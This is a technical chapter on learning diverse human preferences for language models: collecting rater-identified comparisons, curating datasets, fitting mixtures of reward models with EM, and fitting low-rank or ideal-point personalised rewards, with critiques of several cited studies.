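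## Collecting comparisons from which differences can be inferred

When age or country doesn't reliably predict who wants a detailed answer, a developer can infer differences from the raters' own choices. Many existing datasets are unsuitable for this because their makers planned to train a single reward model. The data must record which rater made each choice, include several choices from each rater, and offer answers that differ in ways people care about. It also helps if different people judge the same prompts.

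### Why one comparison per person is not enough

Suppose each rater in the 80/20 example judges one pair, and the short answer wins 76 per cent of the time. This result could come from eighty people who choose the short answer 90 per cent of the time and twenty who choose it 20 per cent of the time, or from 100 people with identical tastes who each choose it 76 per cent of the time. Recruiting a million raters would not show which explanation is right, because both populations would produce the same win rate.

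A second, similar comparison from each person separates them. If tastes are identical, the share of raters who choose the short answer both times is $0.76^2 = 0.578$. In the mixed population it is

$$0.8 \times 0.9^2 + 0.2 \times 0.2^2 = 0.656.$$

| Two choices by the same rater | Identical tastes | The eighty and the twenty |
|---|---|---|
| Short both times | 57.8% | 65.6% |
| One of each | 36.5% | 20.8% |
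| Detailed both times | 5.8% | 13.6% |

With 100 raters, the developer would expect about 36 to switch between answers in the first case and about 21 in the second. Chance typically moves these counts by only four or five, so the developer should be able to tell the two cases apart.

Two choices per person can show that people differ, but not exactly how. If 70 per cent of raters chose the short answer 94 per cent of the time and the other 30 per cent chose it 33 per cent of the time, the results would nearly match those in the right-hand column. Telling these two mixtures apart takes more comparisons per person, and even then there are mathematical limits, which the next section covers.

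More comparisons also help to identify which group a rater belongs to. Even if the developer already knew how often each group chooses detailed answers, a rater who chose the detailed answer once would have only a two-in-three chance of belonging to the twenty. A second detailed choice would raise the chance to 94 per cent. This works only if both pairs of answers test the same preference, because a second pair that differs in tone and not in length reveals little about who likes detail.

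### Whose criteria the raters apply

Collecting many comparisons from each person is of little use if the raters are not applying their own standards. Chen and colleagues object that data collected under a strict rubric reflects the rubric's criteria instead. They draw partly on Pick-a-Pic, a large public dataset of people's choices between AI-generated images. They report that their method, PAL, beat the best earlier reward model even with a single prototype, which gives everyone the same preference. They take this as a sign that the raters' choices may not have varied much, and they blame strict rubrics. They also mention that some projects monitor raters' performance and that a few people often supply much of the data.

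PickScore, the strongest earlier model, was right on 68.0 per cent of 7,804 test comparisons that did not overlap with its training data. A version of PAL trained on the same data was right on 70.0 per cent, with less than a hundredth as many parameters. But PickScore also assumes one preference for everyone, so a higher score for PAL with one prototype could simply mean that PAL is a better single-preference model. Comparing PAL with one prototype to PAL with several on the same data would better test whether the raters agreed. To show that a rubric caused the agreement, someone would have to give the same images to two sets of raters, one with the rubric and one without.

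### Prompts and answers that raters share

If raters write their own prompts, they may choose differently even when their preferences are the same. One rater might ask for a recipe and choose the short answer, while another asks about a tenancy dispute and chooses the detailed one. Each might have chosen as the other did if given the other's prompt.

For *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) built a dataset of simulated raters who all judged answers from one pool of 1,200, written for 60 prompts. If each rater had judged only answers written specially for them, a single reward function could have fitted everyone's judgments by detecting which rater each answer was for.

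PRISM, a public dataset from 2024, illustrates the difficulty. It contains feedback from about 1,500 people in 75 countries on prompts that touch on values, and records who made each choice. But only one person judged each prompt, as Zhang, Milli and colleagues note in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026). The typical participant held six conversations and made 19 choices. The answers in the first turn of each conversation came from 21 language models, but using many models does not guarantee varied answers.

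### Default answers vary less than people's preferences

Zhang and colleagues, most of whom work at Meta, doubted that it does. They gave the example of someone who tells a chatbot, "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others would want a secular one. If models rarely write religious replies, the data will not show who prefers them.

To compare people with models, researchers surveyed 15,000 adults, 3,000 each in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The samples were nationally representative by age, gender, education and region. Each participant saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel tips or a wedding toast, and chose one of four answers. Two answers expressed opposite values, one was balanced, and the fourth was the default answer from the language model Llama 3.3.

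Most of the prompts concerned two dimensions that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel had found in an international survey of values. One runs from traditional values, such as religion and respect for authority, to secular-rational ones. The other runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values. The researchers had first tried four dimensions on about 200 people per country, and these two stood out. Participants in that trial could describe a better answer if none of those offered suited them.

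A secular-rational or self-expression answer scored 1, a balanced answer 0.5 and the opposite answer 0. In every country, participants' average scores clustered around the middle, but many people scored clearly to one side or the other. The distributions were similar across countries, so a developer who grouped these people by nationality would have missed most of the variation.

The team then gave the same prompts to 21 language models and had GPT-4o classify the answers. In English, nearly all the models' scores lay on the secular-rational and self-expression side. Only 41 per cent of participants scored at or above the models' lowest scores on both dimensions. Some models gave more traditional and survival-oriented answers in Hindi. The models included Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.3, so newer systems may behave differently.

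The survey probably exaggerates how much individuals differ. About seven of each person's 20 prompts concerned each of the two dimensions. The main analysis leaves out prompts where the person chose the default answer, which Americans did 61 per cent of the time, so they have about three scored choices per dimension. Someone who picked at random among the other three answers would then score at most one-third or at least two-thirds about three times in four. Each model's score averages over many more prompts, so it varies less by chance.

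Participants chose the default often, from 35 per cent of the time in India to 61 per cent in the United States, which also suggests that many were content with what models usually write. But their other choices included enough traditional and survival answers to keep the average near the middle, and the models rarely wrote such answers in English.

### Making the candidate answers differ

Developers usually get candidate answers by sampling one or more models several times independently. When Zhang and colleagues did this, only 15 per cent of sets of four answers contained a traditional one, and 30 per cent contained a survival-oriented one. GPT-4o began all four of its replies to "I'm procrastinating, can we chat?" with "Of course!" More random sampling did not reliably help, because it can change the wording without changing the values.

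Their alternative is negatively correlated sampling, in which including one kind of response makes similar responses less likely. They told a model to write four responses "that represent diverse values" in one go, so that each could differ from those before it. GPT-4o now offered a chat in one response and suggested five minutes of work in another. The share of sets with a traditional response rose to 60 per cent, and the share with a survival-oriented response to 53 per cent.

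To see whether this affects training, the team obtained three sets of candidate answers to about 6,000 prompts from PRISM. GPT-4o acted as a rater who always prefers one value, and the team then trained a model on its choices. The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B trained with DPO, given as how often GPT-4o judged the trained model's answers closer to that value than the original model's. 50 per cent means no change.

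| Preferred value | One model, independent answers | 21 models, original PRISM answers | One model, negatively correlated answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secular-rational | 52.8% | 52.7% | 70.1% |
| Traditional | 48.9% | 56.3% | 81.2% |
| Self-expression | 67.6% | 63.2% | 95.8% |
| Survival | 50.9% | 61.6% | 80.8% |

Asking one model for different answers helped much more than using 21 models. Across four training methods, two model sizes and four values, negatively correlated answers gave the best result in 31 of the 32 combinations.

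The experiment shows that ordinary candidate answers can conceal a preference. It doesn't show how well the new answers reveal real people's differences, because a simulated rater with one fixed preference is much easier to learn from than a varied population. The instruction to represent diverse values is also a top-down choice. In the 80/20 example, a model could follow it by writing four answers of the same length, which would hide the split.

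### The Community Alignment dataset

Zhang and colleagues used this sampling method to build Community Alignment, with paid raters from the same five countries. In the first turn of each conversation, raters chose among three negatively correlated answers and a default one. In later turns, all four answers were negatively correlated. Each choice among four answers counts as one comparison in the dataset, although a developer can turn it into three by pairing the chosen answer with each of the others. The table compares Community Alignment with PRISM and Anthropic's data on helpfulness and harmlessness.

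| | Anthropic's data | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 169,352 | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Records who made each choice | No | Yes | Yes |
| Raters | 115 | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Median comparisons per rater | Unknown | 19 | 67 |
| Raters per prompt | 1 | 1 | At least 10 for 2,582 prompts |
| Comparisons not in English | 0% | 1% | 66% |

For 44 per cent of comparisons, raters also explained their choice in writing. The instructions told them to rely solely on their own opinion and to ignore what the company or others might value. Careless raters are harder to spot when no choice is wrong, so the team included test prompts for which only one answer was relevant. If the user had asked for a science essay, for example, the other answers might be a recipe or a joke. Auditors also read a sample of the written explanations. These checks can catch inattentive raters without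 penalising unusual tastes, unlike the screening for Safe RLHF, where raters had to match the researchers' own answers.

Raters for Community Alignment wrote some prompts and judged others that the team supplied. The supplied prompts allow direct comparisons between raters, but the team told the model that generated them to avoid topics including politics, mental health and human rights. Raters could raise these topics in their own prompts, but other raters would not usually judge the same answers, so Community Alignment has the same weakness as PRISM on some of the most divisive questions.

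The sample is also less representative than the survey's. All raters needed some English, because they had to read instructions and give explanations in it. People over 55 often needed help by video call to use the software. The team selected 2,215 raters who roughly match their countries' targets for age, gender and ethnicity, but could not balance the group by education. In the full American sample, 77 per cent had at least completed a post-secondary course.

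Even good data may not yield usable differences. Eldagla and colleagues found that fitting personal differences did not reliably improve prediction in either PRISM or Community Alignment. A later section examines this result.

### Choosing whom to ask next

Human judgements are expensive, so a developer may ask people to compare some pairs and use a language model to predict the choices for the rest. The predictions will match some people's preferences better than others'. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, October 2026) proposes welfare-aware preference acquisition (WAPA), a method for choosing which comparisons to give to people.

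A base model first predicts the probability $\hat p$ that a particular person will choose the first of two answers. Three other models make the same prediction, and their average $\hat\mu$ stands in for the true probability. The base model's expected squared error is then

$$s = \hat\mu\,(1-\hat p)^2 + (1-\hat\mu)\,\hat p^{\,2}.$$

If the base model predicts 90 per cent and the others average 30 per cent, $s$ is 0.57. If the base model is undecided at 50 per cent, $s$ is 0.25 whatever the others predict. WAPA therefore favours questions on which the base model is confident but probably wrong over those on which it is unsure.

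The benefit of asking person $i$ also depends on how well the data already represent them:

$$\text{gain} \;\approx\; \frac{s}{M}\; w_i\,\big(\hat U_i + \varepsilon\big)^{\rho-1}.$$

Here $M$ is the number of prompts, $w_i$ is a weight that the developer sets, and $\hat U_i$ is one minus the person's average expected error so far. The constant $\varepsilon$ was 0.5 in the experiments. With $\rho = 1$, the last factor equals 1. With $\rho = -5$, a person whose average error is 0.2 gets 56 per cent more weight than one whose error is 0.1. WAPA picks the comparison with the largest gain, updates that person's $\hat U_i$ and repeats until the budget runs out.

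Ding and colleagues used simulated people from four collections of personas to test the effect on training. WAPA chose 20 per cent of the comparisons, for which existing synthetic labels were revealed, and the base model's predictions filled in the rest. With $\rho = -5$ and double weight for a chosen tenth of the personas, this closed 75 to 86 per cent of the gap in average prediction score between training on predictions alone and training on all the existing labels. An earlier selection method, BAL-PM, closed 50 to 59 per cent, and choosing the comparisons on which the base model was least certain closed 40 to 49 per cent.

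The gap itself was small, so WAPA led BAL-PM by only 0.3 to 0.5 percentage points on average and 0.7 to 1.3 points for the worst-predicted tenth of personas. In a small test, 13 people ranked answers by how well they suited a written persona. WAPA's average rank was 2.30, about the same as with all the true labels (2.31) and better than with random selection (2.75). However, the raters were judging for an imagined person rather than for themselves.

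The choice of whom to favour affected the trained models less than the paper's title suggests. With $\rho = 1$, doubling the weight of the chosen tenth directed over a third of the budget to them and improved the accuracy of their training labels by nine to ten points. But when the team trained models under four priority settings, each measure of prediction for the personas used in training varied by at most 0.13 points, while WAPA's advantage over random selection was at least 0.37 points. Most of the benefit after training therefore seems to come from WAPA's choice of questions.

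WAPA can also miss people whose answers all the models mispredict in the same way. If every model assigns a 90 per cent probability to an answer that the person would reject, $s$ is only 0.09, and WAPA is unlikely to collect that person's answer. This is a realistic worry because the 21 models in the survey have similar leanings.

Uneven selection distorts simple totals as well. If each of the twenty raters who like detail judged four pairs and each of the other eighty judged one, the short answer would win 55 per cent of the pooled comparisons, down from 76 per cent. A developer can reduce both problems by choosing some comparisons at random and estimating the population's preferences from those.

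### What to record

Much of the information needed to infer differences is hard to reconstruct later. For each comparison, a developer should store:

- an anonymous identifier for the rater, which stays the same when the person returns;
- the prompt, who wrote it, and all the answers on offer in the order in which the rater saw them;
- the model that wrote each answer and the instruction it received;
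- the choice, any reason the rater gave, and whether they wanted an answer that was missing;
- the instructions to the rater, including any rubric;
- the date, and whether the rater had judged the same pair before;
- how the developer selected this comparison for this rater, and whether a person or a model supplied the label.

The developer should also document how it recruited and screened the raters. If it removes any raters, it should keep their choices in a separate file with the reason for removal, so that others can check whether it discarded careless work or a minority's preferences.

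## Finding preference groups in the data

If the data record who made each choice, a developer can group raters who make similar choices and train a separate reward for each group. But the developer starts out knowing neither the groups nor their preferences, and needs each to work out the other. Expectation-maximization (EM), a standard statistical procedure, handles this by starting from a guess and alternately improving the rewards and the groups.

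### A mixture of reward models

EM fits a mixture of reward models. The mixture assumes that raters fall into $K$ groups, that group $k$ makes up a share $\eta_k$ of all raters, and that its members choose according to the same reward $r_k$. A rater's group is a latent variable, which means that the data do not contain it and the procedure has to infer it. If rater $i$ made the choices $c_{i1}, \dots, c_{im}$, and $P_k(c)$ is the Bradley-Terry probability of choice $c$ under reward $r_k$, the probability of everything that rater did is

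$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} \eta_k \prod_{j=1}^{m} P_k(c_{ij}).$$

The product covers all of one person's choices, so the procedure needs to know which choices came from the same rater.

Chakraborty and colleagues use EM to find the groups in MaxMin-RLHF. Their Algorithm 2 has four steps:

1. The developer sets the number of groups and provides a starting reward model for each.
2. For each rater, the algorithm calculates how probable that person's choices are under each reward model, and assigns the rater to the model that makes them most probable.
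3. It refits each reward model on the comparisons of the raters in its group.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until the results settle.

### Hard and soft assignment

Algorithm 2 uses hard assignment, which puts each rater entirely in one group. Soft assignment gives rater $i$ a probability $\gamma_{i,k}$ of belonging to each group:

$$\gamma_{i,k} = \frac{\eta_k \prod_j P_k(c_{ij})}{\sum_{\ell} \eta_\ell \prod_j P_\ell(c_{ij})}.$$

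The algorithm then trains each group's reward model on all raters' comparisons, weighting rater $i$'s comparisons by $\gamma_{i,k}$, the probability that the rater belongs to group $k$. Each group's new estimated share is the average of these probabilities over all raters.

In the 80/20 example, a majority rater chooses the short answer with probability 0.9 and a minority rater with probability 0.2. Suppose the procedure has already found these rates. As the previous section noted, a rater who chose the detailed answer in a single comparison has a two-in-three chance of belonging to the minority. If a rater chose it in three of four comparisons, the probability of those choices is $0.1^3 \times 0.9 = 0.0009$ for a member of the majority and $0.8^3 \times 0.2 = 0.1024$ for a member of the minority. After weighting by group size, the rater belongs to the minority with probability 0.97.

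| Rater's choices | Probability of belonging to the minority | Group under Algorithm 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Short twice | 0.01 | Majority |
| Short once, detailed once | 0.31 | Minority |
| Detailed once | 0.67 | Minority |
| Detailed three times, short once | 0.97 | Minority |

The two methods disagree about the rater who chose each answer once. Algorithm 2 ignores group size, so it places this rater in the minority, where such a record is more likely (0.16) than in the majority (0.09). But the majority has four times as many people, so most raters with this record belong to the majority.

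The error persists when the algorithm refits the rewards. If each of the 100 raters judges two pairs, Algorithm 2 puts about 34 of them in the minority. In the refitted model, the majority always chooses the short answer and the minority chooses it 30 per cent of the time. Assigning the raters again changes nothing, so the algorithm stops with a minority that is too large and a majority that is too consistent. The problem nearly disappears with more data. With ten comparisons per rater and the correct rates, hard assignment would misplace fewer than one rater in 100 on average.

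Soft assignment keeps the group sizes right in this example, but two comparisons per person do not fully determine the groups. The shares of raters who chose short twice, once or never add up to one, so only two of them are independent. A mixture of two groups has three unknowns: the size of one group and each group's choice rate. If all the comparisons test the same preference, $K$ groups have $2K-1$ unknowns and need at least that many comparisons per person, so two groups need at least three and four groups need at least seven.

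### A clustering test with simulated raters

Chakraborty and colleagues tested Algorithm 2 on raters simulated by GPT-4. They used three pairs of groups, including the pair described earlier that disagreed about how difficult answers should be. Each test had 60 training raters, 30 from each group, and the algorithm was given the number of groups. After the fourth iteration, it had placed all 60 raters in the correct group.

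This was an easy case because raters with opposite instructions would disagree on most pairs where the two answers differed in difficulty, while raters with the same instruction would rarely disagree. Real people share some preferences with members of other groups and are inconsistent about others. The groups were also equal in size, although the paper is mainly concerned with minorities. The result shows that the algorithm works when the groups are clear, but not whether it would find a small or inconsistent one.

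### Training a policy for each inferred group

In *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2024) combine soft assignment with DPO, which trains a policy directly on comparisons. Their method, EM-DPO, trains one policy per group. It needs no separate reward model because a policy trained with DPO implies a reward, equal to $\beta$ times the logarithm of the factor by which training has raised an answer's probability. EM-DPO uses these rewards to calculate $\gamma_{i,k}$, trains every policy on the weighted comparisons and repeats. A later section covers a further step, which merges the policies into one that limits the loss to the worst-served group.

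In one test, simulated raters answered survey questions in the same proportions as people in Britain, Indonesia, Mexico or Pakistan. EM-DPO received 32 binary choices from each of 1,500 raters but not their countries. For each country, the team reported the best of the resulting policies. Accuracy averaged 73.5 per cent across the four countries, compared with 73.0 for a single DPO policy and 74.0 for policies trained on the true countries. Even the correct labels improved accuracy by only one percentage point, so grouping could add little.

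EM-DPO did better than the single policy on reward margins, averaging 1.38 against 1.03. The reward margin measures how much more strongly a policy favours the chosen answer than the rejected one. But a policy can increase its margin by favouring the same answers more strongly, without getting any more choices right.

### Choosing between two answers or among three

Chidambaram and colleagues argue that if each rater compares only one pair of answers, even infinitely many comparisons may not reveal the groups, while choices among three answers can. The paper's subtitle refers to this as "the necessity of ternary preferences".

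They assume that a person's reward is a weighted sum of known features of the answer. In a simple example, the only feature is length, coded as −1 for a short answer, 0 for a medium one and 1 for a detailed one. Half the raters give length a weight of 2 and half give it a weight of −2. When they compare the short answer with the detailed one, people who like detail choose the detailed answer 98.2 per cent of the time and people who like brevity choose it 1.8 per cent of the time. The average is exactly 50 per cent. Every other pair also averages 50 per cent, so a population with no preference about length would produce identical data.

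Opposing preferences also cancel when the groups are unequal in size. If 60 raters prefer detail and 40 prefer brevity just as strongly, every win rate is the same as it would be if 20 raters preferred detail and 80 chose at random.

When raters choose among all three answers, the two populations look different:

| Answer | Chosen by those who like detail | Chosen by those who like brevity | Both groups, half each | No preference |
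|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 1.6% | 86.7% | 44.1% | 33.3% |
| Medium | 11.7% | 11.7% | 11.7% | 33.3% |
| Detailed | 86.7% | 1.6% | 44.1% | 33.3% |

The two groups' preferences for opposite extremes still cancel out, but few people in either group choose the medium answer. Its low share reveals the split even though each person has chosen only once.

The general result, which Chidambaram and colleagues take from a 2012 econometrics paper, covers any number of features and any distribution of weights that meets these conditions:

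- Raters choose according to the Bradley-Terry formula extended to three or more answers.
- Extreme weights are rare enough, as they are in a normal distribution.
- The answers vary enough in every feature, including by small amounts.
- The prompts and answers a rater sees do not depend on that person's preferences.

The theorem shows that only one distribution of preferences could have produced the data. It assumes unlimited raters and does not show how many a developer needs in practice. The requirement about prompts is not met if raters write their own prompts, because people who like detail may also ask different questions from those who don't.

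"Necessity" is too strong a word when developers collect several choices from each person. As the previous section showed, a second comparison from the same person can reveal a split that doesn't appear in the overall win rates. Chidambaram and colleagues prove that enough varied binary comparisons can also identify one person's weights, but they object that the number required grows with the number of features and becomes impractical for realistic reward models. That objection applies to working out each person's reward separately. If many raters share a reward, their comparisons can be pooled, and the test with four countries used only binary choices.

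In another of their experiments, each simulated rater chose only once. The raters chose phrases that matched one of three invented personalities, the first two of which were exact opposites. The table shows how accurately the best policy for each personality predicted the choices of raters with that personality.

| Method | Personality 1 | Personality 2 (opposite of 1) | Personality 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
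| Single DPO policy | 53.2% | 51.2% | 66.6% |
| EM-DPO, two options | 51.5% | 55.0% | 65.1% |
| EM-DPO, three options | 58.4% | 58.4% | 63.4% |
| Separate policies with true labels | 76.0% | 77.3% | 71.0% |

A third option helped with the opposed personalities, as the theory predicts, but the results remained far below those with true labels. Some of the improvement may have occurred simply because choosing one phrase over two others provides more information than choosing it over one.

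Developers should keep choices among several answers, such as those in Community Alignment, in their original form. Breaking these choices into pairs and discarding the links between them loses the information that made the split visible in the table above.

### Letting the mixture depend on the prompt

A mixture can also describe comparisons instead of people. Shen, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *MiCRo*, use several rewards whose weights depend on the prompt:

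$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k(x)\,\sigma\big(r_k(x,y_1) - r_k(x,y_2)\big).$$

A small network called a router calculates the weights $w_k(x)$. The formula doesn't include the rater, so MiCRo can train on datasets without rater identifiers. Training also takes little compute, because the rewards share an existing reward model, which stays fixed, and differ only in a final layer.

Without identifiers or some other clue to the group, though, a mixture predicts individual choices no better than a single pooled reward. For the pair in the 80/20 example, both predict that the short option will be chosen 76 per cent of the time. Shen and colleagues prove a lower limit on the error of a single reward when groups differ, but the limit is relative to a predictor that is given the group behind each choice.

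MiCRo therefore has a second stage that adds context to the prompt, such as an instruction to give clear, easy-to-follow steps. For each labelled example, it raises the weights of the rewards that predicted the choice well and trains the router to reproduce the new weights. Shen and colleagues used 50 labelled examples for each attribute.

The researchers tested MiCRo on HelpSteer2, which has five attributes, and RPR, which has nine, including humour and scientific rigour. For each attribute, they turned the ratings into comparisons in which the higher-rated answer won. They then mixed the comparisons and removed the attribute labels, so the same two answers could appear in two comparisons with different winners. The table shows average accuracy across attributes.

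| Reward model | HelpSteer2 | RPR |
|---|---|---|
| Single reward | 76.3% | 65.9% |
| Mixture with fixed weights | 76.0% | 78.4% |
| MiCRo after the second stage | 78.3% | 82.2% |
| Best MiCRo reward for each attribute | 81.1% | 92.1% |

The last row is an upper limit because it uses test results to pick the best reward for each attribute. It shows that MiCRo's rewards separated the attributes well, especially on RPR, but the router did not always choose the right reward. On RPR, accuracy for storytelling was 83.8 per cent with a single reward and 75.3 per cent with MiCRo. Shen and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy to the small number of labelled examples.

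MiCRo's large gain on RPR comes largely from the training data, which gave the single reward model contradictory labels and no context to explain them. When both were trained on a large collection of ordinary comparison datasets instead, the single reward model reached 80.0 per cent on RPR and MiCRo was only about one point better. The hidden groups in the main experiments were attributes that a designer had named, so the results show that a mixture can recover a hidden top-down list, but they are not evidence that it can find groups of people.

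### Poor starting points

EM can get stuck if every group starts with the same reward. Each rater then fits all the groups equally well, so soft assignment splits every rater evenly among them and the rewards stay identical after training. In the 80/20 case, both groups would remain at the pooled rate of 76 per cent short answers. EM-DPO starts from identical copies of one model, so Chidambaram and colleagues use a simpler clustering method for the first assignment. They acknowledge that the result depends on this choice.

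A developer can run the procedure from several random starting points and keep the run that best predicts held-out choices. Checking whether each run groups the same raters together is also useful. If two runs predict equally well but divide the raters differently, the data do not determine the groups.

A mixture can also come to rely on a single reward. Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026) saw this happen within 1,000 passes through the data in *PrefMoE*, where they trained mixtures of four rewards for simulated robots using labels from up to 100 crowd workers. They prevented it with a penalty for using the rewards unequally, and MiCRo has a similar penalty.

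Such penalties favour groups of equal size, which is wrong when the true split is 80 to 20. At the strength Shen and colleagues used, MiCRo's penalty is about 0.10 higher for weights of 80 and 20 per cent than for equal weights. That is large compared with the pooled reward's prediction loss of 0.55, so a penalty that keeps a minority's reward from disappearing can also exaggerate the minority's size.

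### Topics and carelessness

An inferred group may reflect the topics of the prompts rather than the raters' values. Chidambaram and colleagues use a comparison method that clusters people by the texts they preferred. If raters write their own prompts, this could sort them by the topics they asked about. MiCRo's weights depend on the prompt by design, so a reward that gets the most weight on legal questions may only reflect what most people want from a legal answer. To check for this, a developer can compare the topics each group judged, then repeat the analysis using only prompts that members of every group have seen.

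Careless raters can also end up in a minority group. Algorithm 2 assigns a rater in the 80/20 pool to the minority if they pick the detailed answer in at least five of ten pairs, and someone clicking at random will do that 62 per cent of the time. Ten careless raters would therefore add about six people to a minority of twenty. Allowing a third group may separate them, since its reward would hardly distinguish between the answers. But attentive people who don't mind about length would join the same group. Test prompts with only one relevant answer can help to tell the careless raters from the attentive ones.

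Yuan and colleagues suggest that a mixture can cope with bad labels by itself. When they reversed an additional 30 per cent of the labels, robots trained with their mixture kept 88 per cent of their original score, compared with 74 per cent for a similar model with one reward. They propose that the router sends corrupted comparisons to a general-purpose reward and so protects the specialised ones. This explanation is doubtful because the router's only input is the robot's movements and the labels were reversed at random, so it cannot detect which ones were reversed.

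### How many groups to look for

Adding a group never worsens the best possible fit to the training data, so the developer needs held-out choices to decide when to stop. If the data shows who made each choice, the developer can infer each person's group from some of their choices and predict the rest. If another group no longer improves those predictions, there is little reason to add it.

The chosen number of groups may still be wrong. Chidambaram and colleagues used four groups for both of their datasets because reward margins peaked at four or rose only slightly with more. But the personality data contained three types, and accuracy showed no trend with the number of groups. Their validation data also included raters from every simulated group. A developer who does not know the groups cannot guarantee this.

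Shen and colleagues found that too few rewards reduced accuracy, while too many did little harm because the surplus ones tended to get low weights. But extra rewards increased the number of labelled examples the router needed. The researchers suggest merging rewards whose predictions on held-out data are highly correlated.

In Yuan and colleagues' experiments, using two rewards instead of one raised the average score on running and walking tasks by 4.2 points, and using four added another 2.7. Multiple rewards had a negligible advantage over one when ten people labeled the comparisons, but a substantial advantage when 100 people labeled the same number. This fits the idea that a more varied pool of people needs more rewards. However, the score measures how well the robots moved, not whether any reward matched a particular group of people.

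A small group is hard to find however carefully the developer chooses the number. Suppose the minority makes up 2 per cent of 1,000 raters. After two comparisons each, about 23 people will have chosen the detailed answer twice, but ten of them will belong to the majority. After four comparisons each, about 20 people will have chosen it at least three times, and 16 of them will belong to the minority. The group can now be detected, but its 20 members have provided only 80 comparisons for learning a reward.

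A minority can also be hidden when raters disagree about something else. Suppose half of the original 100 raters prefer a formal tone and half an informal one, each choosing that way 90 per cent of the time, regardless of their taste in length. Knowing a rater's preferred tone raises accuracy from 50 to 90 per cent on pairs that differ in tone, while knowing their preferred length raises it from 76 to 88 per cent on pairs that differ in length. If both kinds of pair are equally common and the developer allows two groups, the best fit divides people by tone and splits the twenty raters in the minority on length between the groups. Representing both differences takes four groups, and representing ten independent two-way differences would take 1,024. With that many differences, or with tastes that vary by degree, giving each person a position on several shared dimensions is more practical.

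## Finding shared dimensions and each person's weights

A person's taste can fall between two groups. Suppose a newcomer chooses the short answer 60 per cent of the time, while the eighty choose it 90 per cent of the time and the twenty choose it 20 per cent of the time. After 100 of the newcomer's choices, a model with only these two groups would place the newcomer in the majority with near certainty, and would still give the short answer a 90 per cent probability. Observing more choices would push the model closer to certainty without making its predictions more accurate.

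A mixture of the two rewards describes the newcomer exactly. The short answer leads by 2.20 points under the majority's reward and trails by 1.39 under the minority's. Weighting each reward by one half gives a lead of 0.41 points, which the Bradley-Terry formula turns into a 60 per cent chance of choosing the short answer. These weights describe the person's taste, whereas the probabilities $\gamma_{i,k}$ in the previous section expressed uncertainty about the person's group. Those probabilities usually approach 0 or 1 as choices accumulate, but a person's weights can stay at one half however much data the developer collects.

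### A few shared rewards

With $B$ shared reward functions $R_1, \dots, R_B$, person $i$'s reward is

$$r_i(x,y) = \sum_{b=1}^{B} w_{i,b}\,R_b(x,y).$$

Everyone's comparisons help determine the shared functions, but only person $i$'s own choices determine the weights $w_{i,b}$. Statisticians call this a low-rank model. If a table listed every person's reward for every answer, with a row for each person and a column for each answer, the formula would build every row from the same $B$ basic rows. Recommender systems use the same idea to guess what someone will like from a few ratings. Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, point out that a language model has far too many possible prompts and answers for such a table, so they compute the shared functions from features of the text.

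Sharing reward functions across people requires far fewer numbers than learning a separate reward for each person. Suppose an existing model describes each prompt and answer with 4,096 numbers, and a reward is a weighted sum of them. Separate rewards for 1,000 people need $1{,}000 \times 4{,}096$ numbers, or about 4.1 million. Eight shared functions need $8 \times 4{,}096 = 32{,}768$ numbers, and eight weights per person add another 8,000, for a total of about 41,000. More importantly, one person's choices have to determine only eight numbers instead of 4,096.

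Shared functions also avoid the need for a separate group for each combination of differences, which would mean 1,024 groups for ten independent two-way differences. If the effects of these differences on a person's reward simply add up, ten shared functions are enough, or eleven if the weights must be non-negative and sum to one.

The shared functions need not correspond to real groups, however. In the 80/20 example, functions with leads of 2.20 and −1.39 points fit the two groups if the majority puts all its weight on the first function and the minority puts none on it. Functions with leads of 4 and −4 fit equally well if the majority puts 77 per cent of its weight on the first and the minority puts 33 per cent on it. Both versions make identical predictions, so we cannot tell from the choices which is right, and a weight of 77 per cent has no meaning on its own.

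### Ideal points in PAL

PAL, the bottom-up method from Wisconsin, builds on the ideal point model, which Clyde Coombs proposed in 1950. The model places answers and people's ideal points in the same space, and each person tends to choose the answer closer to their ideal point. Suppose the only dimension is length, on a scale from 0 to 10, and someone's ideal is 4. An answer at 3 has a squared distance of 1 and an answer at 8 has a squared distance of 16, so the person will probably choose the one at 3. A reward that only rises or only falls with length could not describe someone who likes medium answers best.

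Chen and colleagues add two things to this model. A small neural network $f$ learns the space from everyone's comparisons, so that distances match how people perceive similarity. And each person's ideal point is a mixture of $K$ shared prototypes $p_1, \dots, p_K$:

$$a_i = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{i,k}\,p_k, \qquad w_{i,k} \ge 0, \qquad \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{i,k} = 1.$$

In variant A, the probability that person $i$ chooses $y_1$ over $y_2$ is

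$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x, i) = h\big(\|f(x,y_2) - f(a_i)\|^2 - \|f(x,y_1) - f(a_i)\|^2\big),$$

where $h$ turns a difference into a probability, as the logistic function does.

A person has the same ideal point for every prompt in variant A. In variant B, the ideal depends on the prompt, so someone can want a short recipe and a detailed explanation of tenancy law. Each prototype is now a function $g_k$ of the prompt, and the reward is

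$$r_i(x,y) = \Big\langle f(y),\; \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{i,k}\,g_k(x)\Big\rangle.$$

The angle brackets stand for the inner product, which is larger the more closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction. As Bose and colleagues observe, variant B is a special case of the low-rank formula, with $\langle f(y), g_k(x)\rangle$ as the shared functions. Variant A is also a special case if $f$ is linear, because when we expand the two squared distances, the term that depends only on the person cancels and the rest is linear in the weights.

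### Training PAL and adding a new person

PAL learns the network, the prototypes and the weights together:

1. The procedure starts with random values for all of them.
2. It draws a random batch of comparisons, usually from several raters.
3. For each comparison, it mixes the prototypes according to that rater's weights, scores both answers and measures how badly it predicted the choice.
4. It adjusts the network, the prototypes and those raters' weights to reduce the error, then draws another batch.

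This procedure adjusts each person's weights gradually, along with everything else it learns, whereas expectation-maximization assigns people to groups in a separate step. In an experiment on summaries, Chen and colleagues gave the weights a learning rate 50 times that of the small network so that raters could move more freely between prototypes.

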